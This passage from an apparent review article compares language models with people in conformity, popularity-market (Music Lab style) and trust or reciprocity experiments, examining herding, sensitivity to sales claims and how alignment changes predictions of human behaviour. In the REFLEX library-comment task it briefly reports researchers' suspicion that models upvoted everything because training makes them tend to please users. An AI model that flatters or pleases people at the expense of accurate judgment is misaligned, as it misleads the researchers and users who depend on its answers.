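| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |

For GPT-4o, the neutral sentence was worth 2.0 per cent, so the two weaker claims had no more effect than an irrelevant fact. The third claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. It differed from the second in having both a larger number and the word "best-selling", so either could explain the jump. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, still preferred the best seller at more than twice the price, but it barely reacted to prices in general.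 The estimates are based on six pairs of products per category, and some changed by up to 8 points when Buecheler and colleagues rephrased the task.

These results don't look like a response to repeated text alone, since each claim appeared only once and GPT-4o distinguished relevant claims from irrelevant ones. A recommendation by audio experts had an effect of 19.8 per cent for headphones but only 1.9 per cent for a coffee machine. Using sales figures in this way may even be reasonable, if popular products tend to be better.

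Buecheler and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would pay similar premiums. The models in both studies also chose on behalf of a customer rather than as the customer. An assistant looking for the best product might rely on sales figures more than a person who is shopping for herself and likes the other headphones. A researcher who wants simulated shoppers would have to test the labels again with personas.

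### Changing only the audience

We could settle much of the dispute by combining Hu and Qu's control with Bito and colleagues' ballots. The model would answer questions that it almost never gets wrong, but that are hard enough for a strong pull toward a wrong answer to show. It would always see the same six wrong answers, while two sentences in the prompt varied the social pressure. The first would say who will see the model's answer: nobody, the six people who gave the wrong answers, or strangers. The second would give the consequence of disapproval, from none to exclusion from the group.

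If a model responds only to repeated text, neither sentence should affect its answers, and removing the six speakers shouldn't either. If it treats the speakers' answers as evidence, it should conform more when they are well informed, regardless of who is watching. If it responds to social pressure, it should conform less in private and more when disapproval has worse consequences. Each condition would need many different questions and wordings, because we would learn little from repeating one prompt 120 times.

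Including an audience that openly values independent answers would also help. A model that responds to what the audience approves of should conform less in front of it, while a model that has only learned to associate being watched with going along would still conform more.

People should take the same test, and Sowden and colleagues offer a practical method. Each participant says some answers aloud and types others, so researchers can compare her public and private answers directly. If Asch's figures are a guide, conformity in people should fall by about 30 points in private. A model that conformed on a third of trials in both conditions would match Asch's best-known conformity rate, but it would not predict what happens when a vote becomes secret.

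## What happens when models replace people in popularity experiments

On a music chart or a review site, each choice changes the numbers that the next person sees, which doesn't happen in a conformity experiment. A small error in how simulated people respond to popularity can therefore grow into a large error in what becomes popular. The simulation will have no runaway hits if simulated people ignore the numbers, but if they follow them too closely, the first few choices will determine the winner regardless of quality.

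### Eight versions of the same market

The classic human study is Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, visited a site where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

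A real market runs only once, so nobody can tell whether a hit would have been a hit anyway. The researchers could check by comparing eight worlds. They measured a song's success by its market share, or fraction of all downloads in a world, and its quality by its market share among people who saw no counts. "Quality" here means only how popular a song is when nobody knows what others chose.

From the market shares, they calculated inequality and unpredictability. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song is equally popular and close to 1 if a single song gets all the downloads. Unpredictability, U, is how much a song's share differs between two worlds, on average:

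U = the average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all songs i and all pairs of worlds j and k

Here p_j(i) is the share of song i in world j. The people who saw no counts were all in one world, so the researchers split that world into two random halves and compared them.

They ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person, and then in a list with the most downloaded song at the top. *Of Songs and Men* (Borghesi and Bouchaud, 2006) gives the approximate results.

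| What participants saw | Inequality (Gini) | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| No counts | 0.22 | 0.0045 |
| Counts, songs in random order | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| Counts, most downloaded first | 0.5 | 0.013 |

In the ranked list, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points from one world to another, which is large given that the average share among 48 songs is about 2.1 per cent. Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

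Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, repeated the experiment with pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals instead of songs. They again found that showing people each other's votes led to an unpredictable market dominated by a few winners.

### Whether the crowd recovers

A song that gets ahead by luck may not stay ahead. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants high download counts beside unpopular songs and low counts beside popular ones. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs eventually recovered, as Epstein and colleagues note in their review of this research.

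van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that recovery is the usual outcome. An inferior option can keep its lead only if the next person picks it with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose A without any information about others, but that by accident 95 per cent of the first choosers do. If later people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them will choose A. Once as many people again have chosen, A's share is down to 75 per cent, so the next group chooses it less than half the time, and the lead melts away.

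Even in Asch's experiments, subjects repeated a unanimous wrong answer only 37 per cent of the time, far too rarely to keep it unanimous. Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies, including Music Lab, and found that in all of them the better options were becoming more popular relative to the others when the experiments stopped. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

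A single vote can still affect later ratings. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They changed scores at random because a comment with a high score may simply be a good comment. MIT News reports that they did this to 101,281 comments over five months. The Living Library's digest of the paper, also titled *Social influence bias*, reports that a false upvote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Readers corrected false downvotes.

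People respond more strongly to some popularity signals than to others. A simulation of this site would need readers who go along with undeserved upvotes but counteract undeserved downvotes.

### How much sensitivity is too much

A simple rule shows why the strength of the response matters so much. Suppose that listeners choose between songs A and B, and that 60 per cent of them would choose A if they saw no counts. Each listener picks A with probability

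s × (A's share so far) + (1 − s) × 0.6

where s is the listener's sensitivity to the crowd. At s = 0, listeners ignore the counts, and at s = 1, they do nothing but follow them. Now suppose that the first ten listeners all happen to pick the same song. The table gives A's expected share after 720 listeners.

| Sensitivity (s) | First ten all pick A | First ten all pick B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
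| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

With each new listener, the expected gap between A's share and 0.6 is multiplied by (n + s)/(n + 1), where n is the number of people who have already chosen. When s is 0, nobody reacts to the accident of the ten early choices, and 710 independent choices dilute it. When s is 0.3, the counts influence everybody, but the market still ends up close to where it would have been without the accident. When s is 0.9, the effect of the accident lasts, and two worlds with identical listeners end up with opposite favourites because their ten early choices differed.

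By van de Rijt's condition, the market with s = 0.9 is still correcting itself, because the next listener's chance of picking A is always slightly below A's current share. But the correction is so slow that bringing A's expected share down from 1 to 0.70 would take about 11 million listeners. With 720 participants, an experimenter couldn't distinguish this slow correction from a permanent mistake.

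Real people's response to popularity may not be linear. In Borghesi and Bouchaud's model, a person takes a song if its general appeal, the person's own taste and a bonus for popularity add up to more than a threshold. The bonus depends on an imitation strength, J, and a song with twice the average market share gets a bonus of J. In a very large population, worlds with the same songs end up alike if J is below a critical value and diverge if it is above.

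Fitting this model to Music Lab, Borghesi and Bouchaud got a J of about 0.17 for the randomly ordered grid and 0.30 for the ranked list. The critical value was about 0.29. If that is roughly right, people looking at a ranked chart are already near the point where accidents take over, and simulated participants who were only somewhat more sensitive would be past it. (With 700 people in a world, the change is gradual.)

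### Thirteen models in the music market

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know the songs' reputations from its training data, and showed the models only titles and lyrics. Each simulated participant had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend.

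The researchers tested 13 models, using 168,480 simulated participants in all. For each model, they created one world of 1,440 participants who saw no recommendation counts. They also created eight worlds of 720 participants each, who saw the counts beside titles listed in random order. In another eight worlds of the same size, participants saw the counts with the most recommended titles listed first.

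To measure how far a world had strayed from the choices that the same model made without counts, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = the sum over all songs i of p_w(i) × log(p_w(i) / p_ind(i))

p_w(i) is song i's share of recommendations in world w, and p_ind(i) is its share in the world without counts. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's total to avoid shares of zero. D is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

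Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times as large as among people when the counts were visible, and about four times as large when the songs were also ranked. These multiples exaggerate the difference in how far the shares moved, because divergence grows faster than the change in share. If A's share without counts is 0.60, a share of 0.65 gives a divergence of 0.005 and a share of 0.75 gives 0.050. The second share has moved three times as far, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

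Ranking the songs raised the models' divergence by about 65 per cent, but the drop from nine to four implies that people's divergence rose by something like three or four times, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that ranking made models behave more like people. People tend to choose from the top of a list even when its order is random, and most of the models hardly did. Epstein and colleagues cite one experiment in which an item's position had twice the effect of its popularity. When songs are ranked, some of what looks like human herding may therefore be people choosing whatever is near the top. The comparison with unranked songs, where the gap is larger, is better evidence of how people and models respond to the counts themselves.

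#### Which models herd

The models also differed widely from one another. With ranked songs, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that answer straight away diverged 2.4 times as much as models that reason at length first when songs were unranked, and 3.2 times as much when they were ranked.

Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on an index of general capability. When songs were ranked, the rank correlation was −0.85, so more capable models herded less. Without ranking, it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of capability from those of reasoning, size and training. But the trend suggests that even stronger models would herd less than these did, at least on a task this simple.

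Unpredictability, measured as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, followed a similar pattern. With ranked songs, it averaged 2.4 percentage points across the models, compared with about 1.3 among people, though GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people there. When the songs and their counts appeared in random order, all 13 models were less predictable than people. GPT-5 may therefore have matched people well in the ranked market partly by coincidence, with people responding to the order of the songs and the model to the counts.

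#### What the first thirty decide

To see how much the outcome depended on early choices, the researchers correlated each song's share among the first 30 participants with its share among later participants. They also correlated its share among all participants in a world with its share in the world without counts, which they used as a measure of its appeal. The table gives both correlations for people and five of the models.

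| Population | First 30 (random order) | Appeal (random order) | First 30 (ranked) | Appeal (ranked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In the ranked market, Gemma 3 4B's later participants almost perfectly copied the order set by the first 30, and that order had little to do with what the model recommended on its own. This result is at least as bad as that of the market with s = 0.9.

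A high correlation with the first 30 can also occur without herding. If all the participants have similar tastes, the first 30 will predict the rest even when nobody sees any counts. GPT-5's figures fit this explanation, since its worlds also stayed close to its independent choices. Simulated participants do have similar tastes. Without counts, the Gini coefficient of the models' recommendations averaged 0.45, compared with about 0.2 for people's downloads. A simulated market would therefore exaggerate how much hits dominate even before any social influence began, and giving the personas favourite genres didn't prevent this.

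#### Markets that don't recover

Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction. They split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half, and measured how well each half agreed with the ranking from the world without counts. A market corrects itself if the later half agrees better:

Δρ = ρ(later half) − ρ(earlier half) > 0

where ρ is the rank correlation. Human markets corrected themselves in 15 of the 16 worlds. Their average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the randomly ordered grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked list. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away from it. With ranked songs, the average change was close to zero.

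A change close to zero can mean that a market strayed and did not recover, as Gemma 3 4B's markets seem to have done, or that it never strayed far. GPT-5's worlds had less to correct than people's did, so a small change there is hardly a failure. As the simple rule shows, a market can also be recovering too slowly to notice within 720 choices. Hashemi and colleagues say that longer runs might have led to correction.

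The more serious difficulty is that the models and the people did different tasks. Music Lab's participants heard real recordings, chose how many to play, and downloaded songs for themselves. The models read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs, and recommended them to others. Lyrics may provide less information about a song than a recording does, and someone unsure of their judgment has more reason to rely on the counts. Someone recommending songs to strangers may also have more reason to consider what strangers like.

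Nobody has given people the same lyrics, list and four picks, so part of the ninefold gap could come from differences in the task. The differences among the models are more reliable because every model did the same task. Lowering the temperature did not reduce herding among the eight models that the researchers retested.

### Two markets without a herd

The opposite failure occurred in REFLEX, the collection of miniature social experiments on which simulated participants did much worse than the same models' predictions. Two of its 30 tasks are about popularity, and both got a net directional score of exactly 0, for different reasons.

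One task is based on Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. Twelve simulated readers, one after another, see a comment in favour of longer library hours during exams and can vote it up, vote it down or abstain. The comment starts with a score of either 0 or +1. Zheng and colleagues did 40 runs with their eight models, and in 30 of them the starting score made no difference to the votes. It shifted the votes in the same direction as in people in five runs, and in the opposite direction in the other five.

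One of these was the run mentioned earlier, in which all 12 readers voted the comment up whatever its starting score. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models tend to please users because of their training. That may be so, but the comment also supported longer library hours during exams, which few students would oppose. Whatever the reason, when every reader votes for a comment that starts at 0, an extra starting vote can't increase the number who vote for it.

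The other task is a small version of Music Lab in which eight agents make choices over eight rounds, with download counts either visible or hidden. Showing the counts made a difference in all 40 runs, but the effect matched the human direction in only half of the runs and was reversed in the rest, as would be expected by chance.

### How models could follow too little and too much

Models ignore popularity in one experiment and follow it strongly in another. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and more than one may contribute.

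Group size is the obvious limitation of the miniature music market. If 64 listeners (eight agents times eight rounds) choose independently, and each picks A with probability 0.6, chance alone gives A's share a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 720 listeners, it's under 2. Chance variation among only 64 choices could easily hide a moderate effect of visible counts, whether the listeners are people or models. REFLEX also has the same eight agents choose repeatedly, whereas Music Lab allowed each person to take part only once.

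Zheng and colleagues tried larger groups with one model, GLM-5.3. Using one and a half times or twice as many agents did not significantly change its overall score on the 30 tasks. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because 16 agents are still very few compared with 720, and the score is an average over tasks that mostly have nothing to do with charts.

The ceiling is enough to explain the result for the library comment. A fair test would use comments that about half of the readers vote for when the starting score is 0, so that a different starting score could raise or lower that share.

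Limited attention probably matters too. Someone choosing among 48 unfamiliar songs can't try them all, and download counts are a quick way to decide where to start. Epstein and colleagues describe an analysis of Music Lab which found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. They also describe a version with only ten songs, where people had time to play every one and the researchers found no effect of social influence.

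Hashemi and colleagues' results agree with this. When they let the simulated participants read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence in the ranked market fell from 1.19 to 0.75. REFLEX showed its readers a single comment, with no others to choose from. On the news site Muchnik and colleagues studied, many comments competed for readers' attention, which may be one reason a single vote had an effect there.

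The signal was also much stronger in the large simulated markets. A starting score of +1 is weak evidence of popularity, while a leading song in a world of 720 participants can collect hundreds of recommendations. The count appears when the model picks titles and again when it reads the lyrics, and in the ranked worlds the prompt also includes a note that the titles are in order of popularity. Similarly, the simulated shoppers in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment hardly reacted to modest sales claims but often reacted strongly to large ones.

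A model like that would respond too little to the counts at the start of a market, when they are low, and too much later. No single value of s could describe it, and a test with one fixed count could make it look either unaffected by the counts or too easily swayed by them.

Finally, the models in REFLEX are newer than most of those in the music market. If herding declines with capability, they should be less likely to follow a popularity count. Nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so this remains a guess.

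### Popularity in a social media feed

An experiment on a simulated social network shows how much a model's response to popularity can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) created 558 agents on an imitation of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. The agents' profiles and follower links came from real users, and all the agents ran on Qwen-8B, a small model. Each agent saw how many likes and reposts a post already had, and could like it, repost it, quote it with a comment, or move on.

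Peng and colleagues varied the length of the feed, from 7 to 33 posts, and what the prompt said about other users. One version of the prompt stated no norm. The others stated a descriptive norm, with either liking or reposting as the typical response.

The agents engaged much more with popular posts. The researchers measured popularity on a logarithmic scale, and their regression coefficients imply the following chances that an agent would do more than read a post.

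| Norm in the prompt | Posts in the feed | Popularity of 0 (%) | Popularity of 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 86 |
| None | 33 | 2 | 43 |
| Reposting is typical | 7 | 4 | 87 |
| Reposting is typical | 33 | 1 | 96 |

A longer feed made the model respond more to popularity when the prompt described reposting as typical, but less when the prompt stated no norm. Scarce attention alone can't explain this, because it should make popularity matter more in a longer feed under either prompt. With the same model, profiles and starting posts, sensitivity to popularity can change because of one passage in the prompt that isn't about popularity.

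The stated norm also changed how the agents engaged. Reposts were rare without it. When the prompt said that about 90 per cent of shares were reposts and the rest quotes, reposts made up between 62 and 83 per cent of all engagement, depending on the length of the feed. Peng and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the agents used the norm as information about other people and were not just obeying an instruction. The evidence is weak, because a longer feed could also change how closely a small model follows its instructions. The norm about liking had less room to change behaviour, since agents who engaged already preferred liking without being told it was typical.

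The popularity figures need more caution than the norm figures, because the researchers assigned the norms but let popularity develop by itself. A post may have many likes because Qwen-8B tends to like posts of that kind, so the next agent, also Qwen-8B, would probably like it whether or not it saw the count. Muchnik and colleagues changed scores at random to rule out this explanation. Without that step, it is impossible to tell how much of the jump from 6 to 86 per cent comes from the numbers beside the post rather than the post itself.

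## What happens when models replace people in reciprocity experiments

In a reciprocity experiment, people respond to what one particular person has done to them or to somebody else, rather than to a crowd of strangers as in a popularity experiment. Reciprocity means treating a kind partner differently from an unkind one, so a simulated participant that gives the same amount to everyone isn't reciprocating, even if it matches people's average generosity exactly.

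### The trust game

In a study published in 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the trust game, the usual test of direct reciprocity, with 120 students at the University of Minnesota. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments rebuilt for simulated participants, summarises the design. A sender had $10 and chose how much to pass to a receiver in another room. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. Thirty-two pairs played without knowing how others had played, and another 28 pairs first read a report on those 32 pairs' choices.

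A receiver who cares only about money keeps everything, and a sender who expects this sends nothing. Returning money therefore suggests that the receiver feels some obligation to repay, but she might also do it out of generosity or because she dislikes unequal outcomes. To identify reciprocity, we need to know whether she treats senders better when they trusted her with more money.

### The right average without the response

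A comparison can easily miss this. In an invented example, the sender sends x dollars and the receiver gets 3x. People return a share of 0.10 + 0.05x of the tripled sum, so they return a larger share to more trusting senders. A model playing the receiver always returns a share of 0.35.

| Sent ($) | People return ($) | Sender's net result ($) | Model returns ($) | Sender's net result ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
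| 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 3.15 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 5.25 | +0.25 | 5.25 | +0.25 |
| 7 | 9.45 | +2.45 | 7.35 | +0.35 |

When the sender sends $5, people and the model return the same share. If senders are equally likely to send $3, $5 or $7, the average share returned is also 0.35 for both, so a researcher who compares only the averages will find no difference. But raising the amount sent from $3 to $7 earns the sender $3.20 more when the receiver is a person and 20 cents more when it is the model.

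The difference would matter even more if the game were repeated. A sender who sends x dollars nets 0.15x² − 0.7x with people and 0.05x with the model. With people, she loses money if she sends less than about $4.67, so she has reason to send either nothing or a lot. The model always returns slightly more than she sent, so she has little reason to change what she does. A simulation of how trust grows or collapses would therefore be wrong from the second round on, even though the average share returned in the first round was right.

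Recent work on models' expectations of human trustworthiness can't rule out this kind of error. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) showed 20 models five past trust games and asked what share the receiver would return in a new one. They used each answer to generate five more games, showed those to the model, and repeated this 30 times. The starting examples lose their influence, and the answers settle on what the model expects by default. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human results, which average a share of 0.372 in a large meta-analysis. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted smaller shares.

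However, Yan and colleagues generated all five games from a single share, whether the sender had sent $1 or $9, so the examples never showed receivers treating trusting senders better, except by chance. The question was also about what somebody else would do, so a good answer is a correct prediction rather than a human-like choice.

### Trust games with early chatbots

In one of the first trust game studies with models, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play senders with 53 invented personas. It sent an average of $6.90 when the receiver could return money and $6.30 when the receiver couldn't. People in an earlier study had sent $6.00 and $3.60. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. GPT-4 did send more when it could be repaid, but only by 60 cents on average, compared with $2.40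 for people, so most of what it sent didn't depend on being repaid.

Xie and colleagues also ran 16 repeated games, looking for three patterns they had seen among people. Receivers usually returned more than the sender had sent, the share they returned stayed fairly stable between rounds, and the amounts didn't fluctuate often. GPT-4 showed each pattern in at least 14 of the 16 games. But these patterns are a poor test of whether one player responds to the other, because the model that always returns 0.35 of the tripled amount would pass too. It returns slightly more than it was sent (3 × 0.35 = 1.05), its share never changes, and it gives the sender no reason to vary the amount.

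In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. In a single round, the chatbots sent about half their points, as people did. They returned between 23 and 32 per cent of the points they held, while people returned 17 per cent.

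The differences were larger when the same two players played six rounds together. Among people, when the receiver's returned share rose by 10 percentage points, the sender's share in the next round rose by about 14. When the sender's share rose by 10 points, the receiver's rose by about 3. For ChatGPT-4, the corresponding increases were 0.3 and 0.2 points.

ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent of its points in the first round of this game, so it may simply have been splitting them equally. Under an equal split, a sender who sends nothing gets 6 of the receiver's 12 points, and a sender who sends everything gets 24 of 48. The generous sender does better, but the mean one still gains points, so the receiver never punishes a sender for giving nothing.

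The chatbots' responses also depended on the version of the game. In another version, a die roll could end the game after any round. When Ou and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to be unselfish, a 10-point rise in the sender's share raised ChatGPT-4's share by 0.3 points in the ordinary six-round game and by 2.8 points in the die-roll version. The larger figure is close to the human one, but a researcher who ran only one version would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

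These chatbots are long out of date. Each one also played both sender and receiver, with several games in a single request, so the two were hardly separate participants. The 82 people in the comparison were all women. The results are mainly useful as a warning that a model that makes a human-like first move may not reply as a person would.

### Games with a single round

Some of the best evidence in favour of simulated players comes from games where players can't respond to each other's moves. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat an experiment first run with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. The payoff for defecting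 against a cooperator varies from 5 to 15, and the payoff for cooperating with a defector varies from 0 to 10, which makes 121 different games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others even a selfish player should cooperate.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small aligned model, played each game 20 times without a persona. Its cooperation rates across the games correlated with people's at 0.89. The correlation was 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, game theory's prediction when each player makes the best choice given what the other does. Llama cooperated slightly less often than people overall, 40 per cent of the time compared with 48.

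That is a strong result for such a small model, but the human pattern appeared in full only when Cera Palatsi and colleagues guided Llama through the reasoning and had a second model discard answers that contained errors of logic. When they asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. Qwen and Mistral matched people less well, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.70, and Qwen's choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium. Without the human data, a researcher would not have known which model and method to trust. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered Llama's predictions for 320 games that the original experiment didn't include, so a new experiment with people could provide a fairer test.

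Even if Llama passes, its success can't show that it reciprocates kindness, only that it weighs payoffs roughly as people do. Players in these games learn what the other did only after both have chosen, when the game is over.

### Predicting people who have a history

Models may be worse stand-ins for people once players have a history together, possibly because of the training that makes them useful as assistants. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this on 120 pairs of models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Each pair had a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, such as a version of Llama before and after alignment.

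The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product whose quality only the seller may know. The person is the buyer, who over 20 rounds can learn whether to believe the seller.
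- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and the person can also walk away and deal with someone else.
- In the matrix games, people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and everything that had happened so far, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The table gives the wins for base models first, then for aligned models.

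| Game | Human decisions | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | not measured | not measured |

Across all rounds, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. In the first round, when there was no history, aligned models won more often in all three games where the researchers could measure this, but only their lead in bargaining was clearly larger than chance would produce.

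Aligned models also did better than base models in two kinds of task without any history. In 2,416 single-round games with about 93,000 human decisions, aligned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. In choices between lotteries, aligned models won 62 to 28. Alignment therefore probably does not simply damage a model's ability to predict people. The results also fit Llama's success in the Barcelona games, where it was an aligned model playing single rounds.

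Prompt format doesn't explain the results. Base models still won about five times as often, whether both models received plain text or the chat format that only aligned models were trained on. The pattern also held when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, with base models winning 105 of 108 comparisons. Their advantage tended to grow with model size.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what people endorse. In a single round, what people do is often similar to what they endorse. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and adjust to their opponent's earlier moves, and a model trained to give approved responses will tend to underestimate this behaviour.

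This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate retaliation. From the second round on, the model also sees the person's own earlier choices. Someone who has rejected four offers may be likely to reject a fifth because she is stubborn, whatever her opponent has just done. Base models learn only to continue texts, so they may be better at picking up a player's habits, which would give them the same advantage in later rounds as a better grasp of reciprocity would. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent or from making better use of the history. A researcher could separate the two by keeping the person's own past choices fixed and changing only what the opponent did.

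"Normative" is also a somewhat awkward label for the aligned models. In the single-round games, their predictions correlated more closely with the Nash equilibrium than those of base models did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). In a prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to defect, whereas alignment is supposed to favour fair and cooperative behaviour. Aligned models may reproduce textbook answers as well as approved behaviour, and we can't tell from Shapira and colleagues' results how much each contributes.

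The count of wins also needs careful interpretation, because more than half of the 480 possible comparisons were excluded, either because a model gave too little probability to the available answers or because neither model predicted people well. A win can also be narrow. Among the largest models, the typical difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the matrix games. The matrix games include the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is the closest of these games to a pure test of reciprocity.

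All 120 pairs were open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the leading commercial developers don't release their base models. The people had also played against language models. Those in the first three games didn't know this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible. Against other people, they might have faced more retaliation and retaliated more themselves.

Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating repeated interactions. This goes beyond their experiment, where every prediction started from a real person's history. A simulated participant has to build up its own history, so any mistake it makes becomes part of what it responds to in the next round. Base models are also awkward to use with loosely structured prompts, which cut the probability they assigned to the available answers from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent.

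#### The same neighbours or new ones

If history matters to players, their behaviour should depend on whether they keep meeting the same people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included a test of this when they compared people with Llama 4 in a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In one condition, players keep the same neighbours throughout. In the other, they get new neighbours every round, so they can't repay anyone in particular.

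| Network | People, same neighbours (%) | People, new neighbours (%) | Llama 4, same neighbours (%) | Llama 4, new neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 37 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Some players with many more neighbours | 41 | 32 | 31 | 36 |

Keeping the same neighbours raised people's cooperation by about 8 percentage points in both networks. Among the Llama 4 agents, it raised cooperation by about 5 points in the grid and lowered it by about 5 in the other network. An experiment on reciprocity is meant to measure this effect, and Llama's has the wrong sign in one network even though all four of its averages are within 10 points of the human ones. A researcher who looked at each condition separately might miss the error. The simulated figures seem to come from a single run of each condition, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

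### Judging those who refuse to help

To reciprocate indirectly, people must judge how someone has treated others. Nearly all of the 21 models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* agreed about how to treat people with good reputations, but the models disagreed about how to treat people with bad ones, such as whether it is wrong to refuse to help a colleague who never helps anyone.

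Theorists distinguish four norms by how they answer this question. The last column of the table gives the share of encounters in which one person helps another in the study's mathematical model. The model has 100 people, who all judge by the same norm and know each other's reputations. The recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, and people gradually copy whichever behaviour leaves them best off.

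| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Encounters with help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24 |

Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a cheat damages her own reputation, so people have a reason not to punish cheats, and cheats do relatively well. Under simple standing, her refusal doesn't hurt her reputation. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a cheat. Under shunning, everybody who deals with a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

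Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing. They approved of helping a bad person and differed mainly in how readily they excused refusing to help one. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

These differences could matter a great deal in a simulated community, where the best norm depends on how reputations spread. When people form their own opinions instead of sharing a public record, they may disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Under stern judging, each disagreement causes more disagreements, and with Llama 3.3 70B's norm, cooperation fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm was close to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation. It produced only moderate cooperation, but cooperation held up much better without a public record.

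When the researchers told four models to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. If everyone agrees on each person's reputation, this norm produces less cooperation than simple standing does, so a model given this goal can adopt a less effective rule.

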